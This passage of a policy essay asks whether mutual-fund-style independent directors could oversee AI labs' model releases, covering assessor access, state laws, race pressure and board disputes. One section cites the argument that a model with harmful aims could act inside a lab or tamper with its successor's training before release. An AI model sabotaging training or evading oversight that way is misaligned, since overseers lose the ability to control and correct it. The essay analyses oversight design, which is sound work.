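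The rules on talking to employees drew the most criticism. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would probably not want OpenAI to know about the conversation beforehand.

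Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but he also thinks the program falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce, one of the partners, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Another partner, Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but it does not give directors a separate source of information.

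### Who chooses the assessor

Under the 1970 Act, a fund's non-interested directors choose its auditor, but at both labs the managers chose the assessors. If the fund rule applied, the professor and the judge would select the assessor, set the questions and receive the full report before they voted, and managers could not end the assessment just because they disliked it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an assessor without such protection cannot check a lab at all. Gyges writes that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR also discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an auditor with ties like these would probably have to withdraw.

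The objection about authority is right, but the one about friendship is weaker. Fund law does not disqualify a director for having friends at the adviser, and METR's people hold no equity, which meets Anthropic's own minimum requirement for an independent evaluator. Since Gyges wrote, METR has also shown that it will contradict Anthropic in public, at least on the warning threshold, though it has not yet had to report anything that would prevent a major release.

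An assessor can't take over the directors' duty to request and evaluate information. METR and Transluce have agreed to investigate certain questions, but nobody has asked them to decide whether a model should be released. The assessor's access helps the directors only if they read its report.

### Who could hold the two directors to account

The SEC can inspect a fund adviser's records without waiting for anyone to sue. Since 2004 it has also required funds to keep the written materials that directors considered when they approved the adviser's contract, so an inspector can review them years later. No agency routinely inspects what an AI lab's directors read before a release. The table compares the fund remedies with those available against a lab at the end of 2026.

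| Remedy | Who can use it | What it offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 36(b) | The SEC or any shareholder of the fund | Repayment of the excess fee, going back one year |
| SEC inspection | The SEC | Access to records at any time, and enforcement if it finds violations |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement | California's attorney general | A court ruling on whether OpenAI broke its promises |
| Duty of oversight in Delaware | The company's shareholders | Damages paid to the company |
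| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The state and, from 2028, independent auditors | Published safety plans and yearly audits |

The three state laws mainly require labs to write and publish safety plans and to report incidents. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while New York will allow 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits will come closest to an SEC inspection, because they happen whether or not anyone has complained.

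The fines are small for companies of this size. If a month's delay costs the lab $1 billion, it loses $1 million about every 43 minutes. A lab that expected no penalty beyond the fine would break the rule and release the model. The laws probably matter more for the records they create than for the fines. A shareholder could use those records to show that directors knew about a danger, or that the company published a safety plan and ignored it.

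A copy of section 36(b) would help even less with a serious accident, because recovery can't exceed what the defendant received. If a lab gained $1 billion by releasing a model a month early, and the model then caused $200 billion of damage, the lab would repay at most half of one percent of the damage. The professor and the judge would owe nothing. Victims could bring ordinary injury lawsuits, but they would have to prove that the lab was at fault, and they couldn't collect more than the lab has.

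Section 36(a) is a better model for directors because it lets the SEC ask a court to bar a fund director for personal misconduct. A regulator with that power over labs could act against a director who approved releases without reading the board papers. It should not be able to punish a director who read them, gave honest reasons and turned out to be wrong, because sensible people would then refuse to serve.

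### No market price and no refund

Judges applying the *Gartenberg* factors can compare a fund's fee with what other funds pay, which gives them an imperfect but numerical benchmark. The professor and the judge have no such benchmark for an acceptable risk of catastrophe. They could compare the new model's test results with those of rivals' models, but Judge Posner's objection in *Jones v. Harris* would apply even more strongly to that comparison. If every lab releases its models too early, each release looks normal beside the others.

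Mistakes about fees are also easier to correct than mistakes about releasing a model. An adviser that overcharged a fund by $10 million can return the money. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help. If the lab has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it can't switch off the copies other people have.

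The difference depends partly on how a lab releases a model, and the two directors could use that. They might approve access for a few hundred customers for 60 days, after which the approval would lapse unless they renewed it, as a fund's contract with its adviser does. To get a renewal, the lab would have to return with evidence from actual use, and the directors would never have to accept the whole risk in one vote. This works poorly for published weights, so the first vote on those should be much harder to win.

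### Whom the two directors serve

If the lab in the example is an ordinary company, the professor and the judge owe their loyalty to it and its shareholders, not to the outsiders a model might harm. Fund law would have removed everyone with a personal stake, but the duty of the two who remain could still favor releasing the model.

A release rule would therefore have to change the directors' duty as well as who votes. California and Delaware changed the duty at OpenAI by requiring directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. That solves the problem of loyalty to shareholders, but directors still have to guess what everybody else would want. Nearly all fund shareholders prefer a lower fee for the same service, whereas people outside the lab disagree about how much risk to accept for a better medical assistant. Some would use the model, while others would only bear the danger.

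### If a rival releases first

A fund's directors don't have to worry that someone else will charge their shareholders a fee they refuse. The professor and the judge do have to worry that delaying a release may increase the risk of an accident at a rival. In the earlier example, another month of testing cuts the chance of a $200 billion accident from 2% to 1%, which saves the public $2 billion on average. Suppose that customers meanwhile turn to a rival with weaker safeguards, and that this raises the chance of a similar accident there by 0.6 percentage points. The added risk costs the public $1.2 billion on average, which reduces the benefit of waiting to $800 million. If the rival's risk rises by more than one percentage point, waiting does more harm than good.

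Managers may argue that a less careful company is about to release a similar model. Nobody in the boardroom knows whether the probability of that is 0.6 or 0.06, and the managers have a reason to suggest a high number. The directors should ask for the evidence behind the estimate, since almost any release would look justified if they accepted the claim without it.

Unlike a voluntary arrangement, the 1970 Act applied to American mutual funds generally, so an adviser did not lose customers to a competitor whose directors had no vote. A law covering every American lab would similarly reduce the pressure to release first, although foreign labs could still do so. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this does not oblige them to delay a release.

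### What happens before the release

A vote on release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of finished models can come too late, and the argument applies equally to directors' votes. A model with harmful aims could act inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor long before customers see it. Safety also depends heavily on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

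Some of the risk may not involve a misbehaving model. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. A lab could become much faster at building powerful AI without releasing anything, and the independent directors would have no vote on it.

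The independent directors could vote at more points, for example before the lab starts an unusually large training run, before employees widely use a model, and before customers get it. With those three votes per model, a lab with four major models a year would need twelve votes. Fund directors approve dozens of contracts a year, so that number is manageable. Overseeing the lab between votes is harder, because training and internal use continue between board meetings and a danger can appear partway through. For that, the directors need something like a fund's compliance officer, who reports to them between meetings, and a standing rule about which events require managers to pause.

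### What a ban on ties costs

A strict independence test is practical for funds because a competent outsider can learn to read a fee comparison. Far fewer people can judge whether a test for deception in an AI model is sound, and many of them work for a lab, used to work for one or own shares in one. At the hypothetical lab, only the professor and the judge passed the strict test, and only the professor had technical expertise. If the professor had been consulting for the lab, the judge would have been the only director to pass.

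Duchin and colleagues' study of ordinary companies suggests that excluding experts with ties to the lab could weaken its board, since adding outside directors hurt performance where information was hard to get. The board could still keep some of that expertise. A chip supplier's executive can explain chips to the board and then leave the room before the vote. A former lab researcher could qualify after selling any shares and waiting two years, the period section 2(a)(19) uses for business ties, although two years is a long time in AI. A judge on the board can ask why the staff skipped a test without understanding neural networks, but needs someone to explain whether the answer makes sense. The directors could hire their own experts, as fund directors can.

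### Too little or too much

Many critics of arrangements like OpenAI's and Anthropic's expect directors with a public mission to do too little. Labs need investors, partners and employees, who can all punish a board that gives up profit. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, takes Altman's return in 2023 as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its early commitments.

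Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but think people have overlooked the opposite danger. They call directors "self-appointed mission guardians" if they choose their own successors and can override investors for a mission. Such directors answer to nobody, and nobody can tie their pay to results, because benefit to humanity can't be measured the way profit can. They may therefore do too much, and damage both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests: an ice cream maker, OpenAI and Anthropic.

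When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it kept control of finance and operations but agreed that a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission.

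Customers organized counterboycotts, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides sued each other. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream forever. The directors' attempt to stop the sales had hurt investors and made the sales permanent, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

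They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The attempt to remove Altman failed, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Fried told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, though he was not calling them bad people or saying they had done the wrong thing.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are a small sample. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's losses are hard to attribute to the directors alone, because Unilever was also facing rising costs and, in January 2022, investors' anger over its bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be today if its directors had done nothing. Better preparation might also have changed the result.

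For a release rule, the most useful reply is that a separate vote gives directors a much narrower role. The Ben & Jerry's board had an open-ended mission and could start a public fight over foreign policy. The professor and the judge can only approve or reject a particular model. They can't dismiss the chief executive or speak for the company, and if they are wrong, the product is usually just late. The 1970 Act limited non-interested directors in the same way, and they are not accused of ruining funds.

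Even so, either of two directors with a veto could block every release for a year out of excessive caution. The public would lose any benefits from the models, and the lab's best researchers might leave for a company that releases its work. One stubborn director would have less power in a larger group, and requiring directors to give written reasons and vote again within 30 days would make it harder to block a model indefinitely without new evidence. But these changes would also give managers more chances to wear the directors down.

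Fried and Reiter prefer a different protection, a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders dismiss Anthropic's trustees. They argue that the threat of dismissal makes the trustees less likely to go too far, but concede that it also makes them more likely to do too little. A lab's stockholders, unlike a fund's, also gain from the decision that the trustees' directors may need to block. If Mowshowitz has read Anthropic's later registration statement correctly, outside investors can no longer use the switch unless the founders and employees join them.
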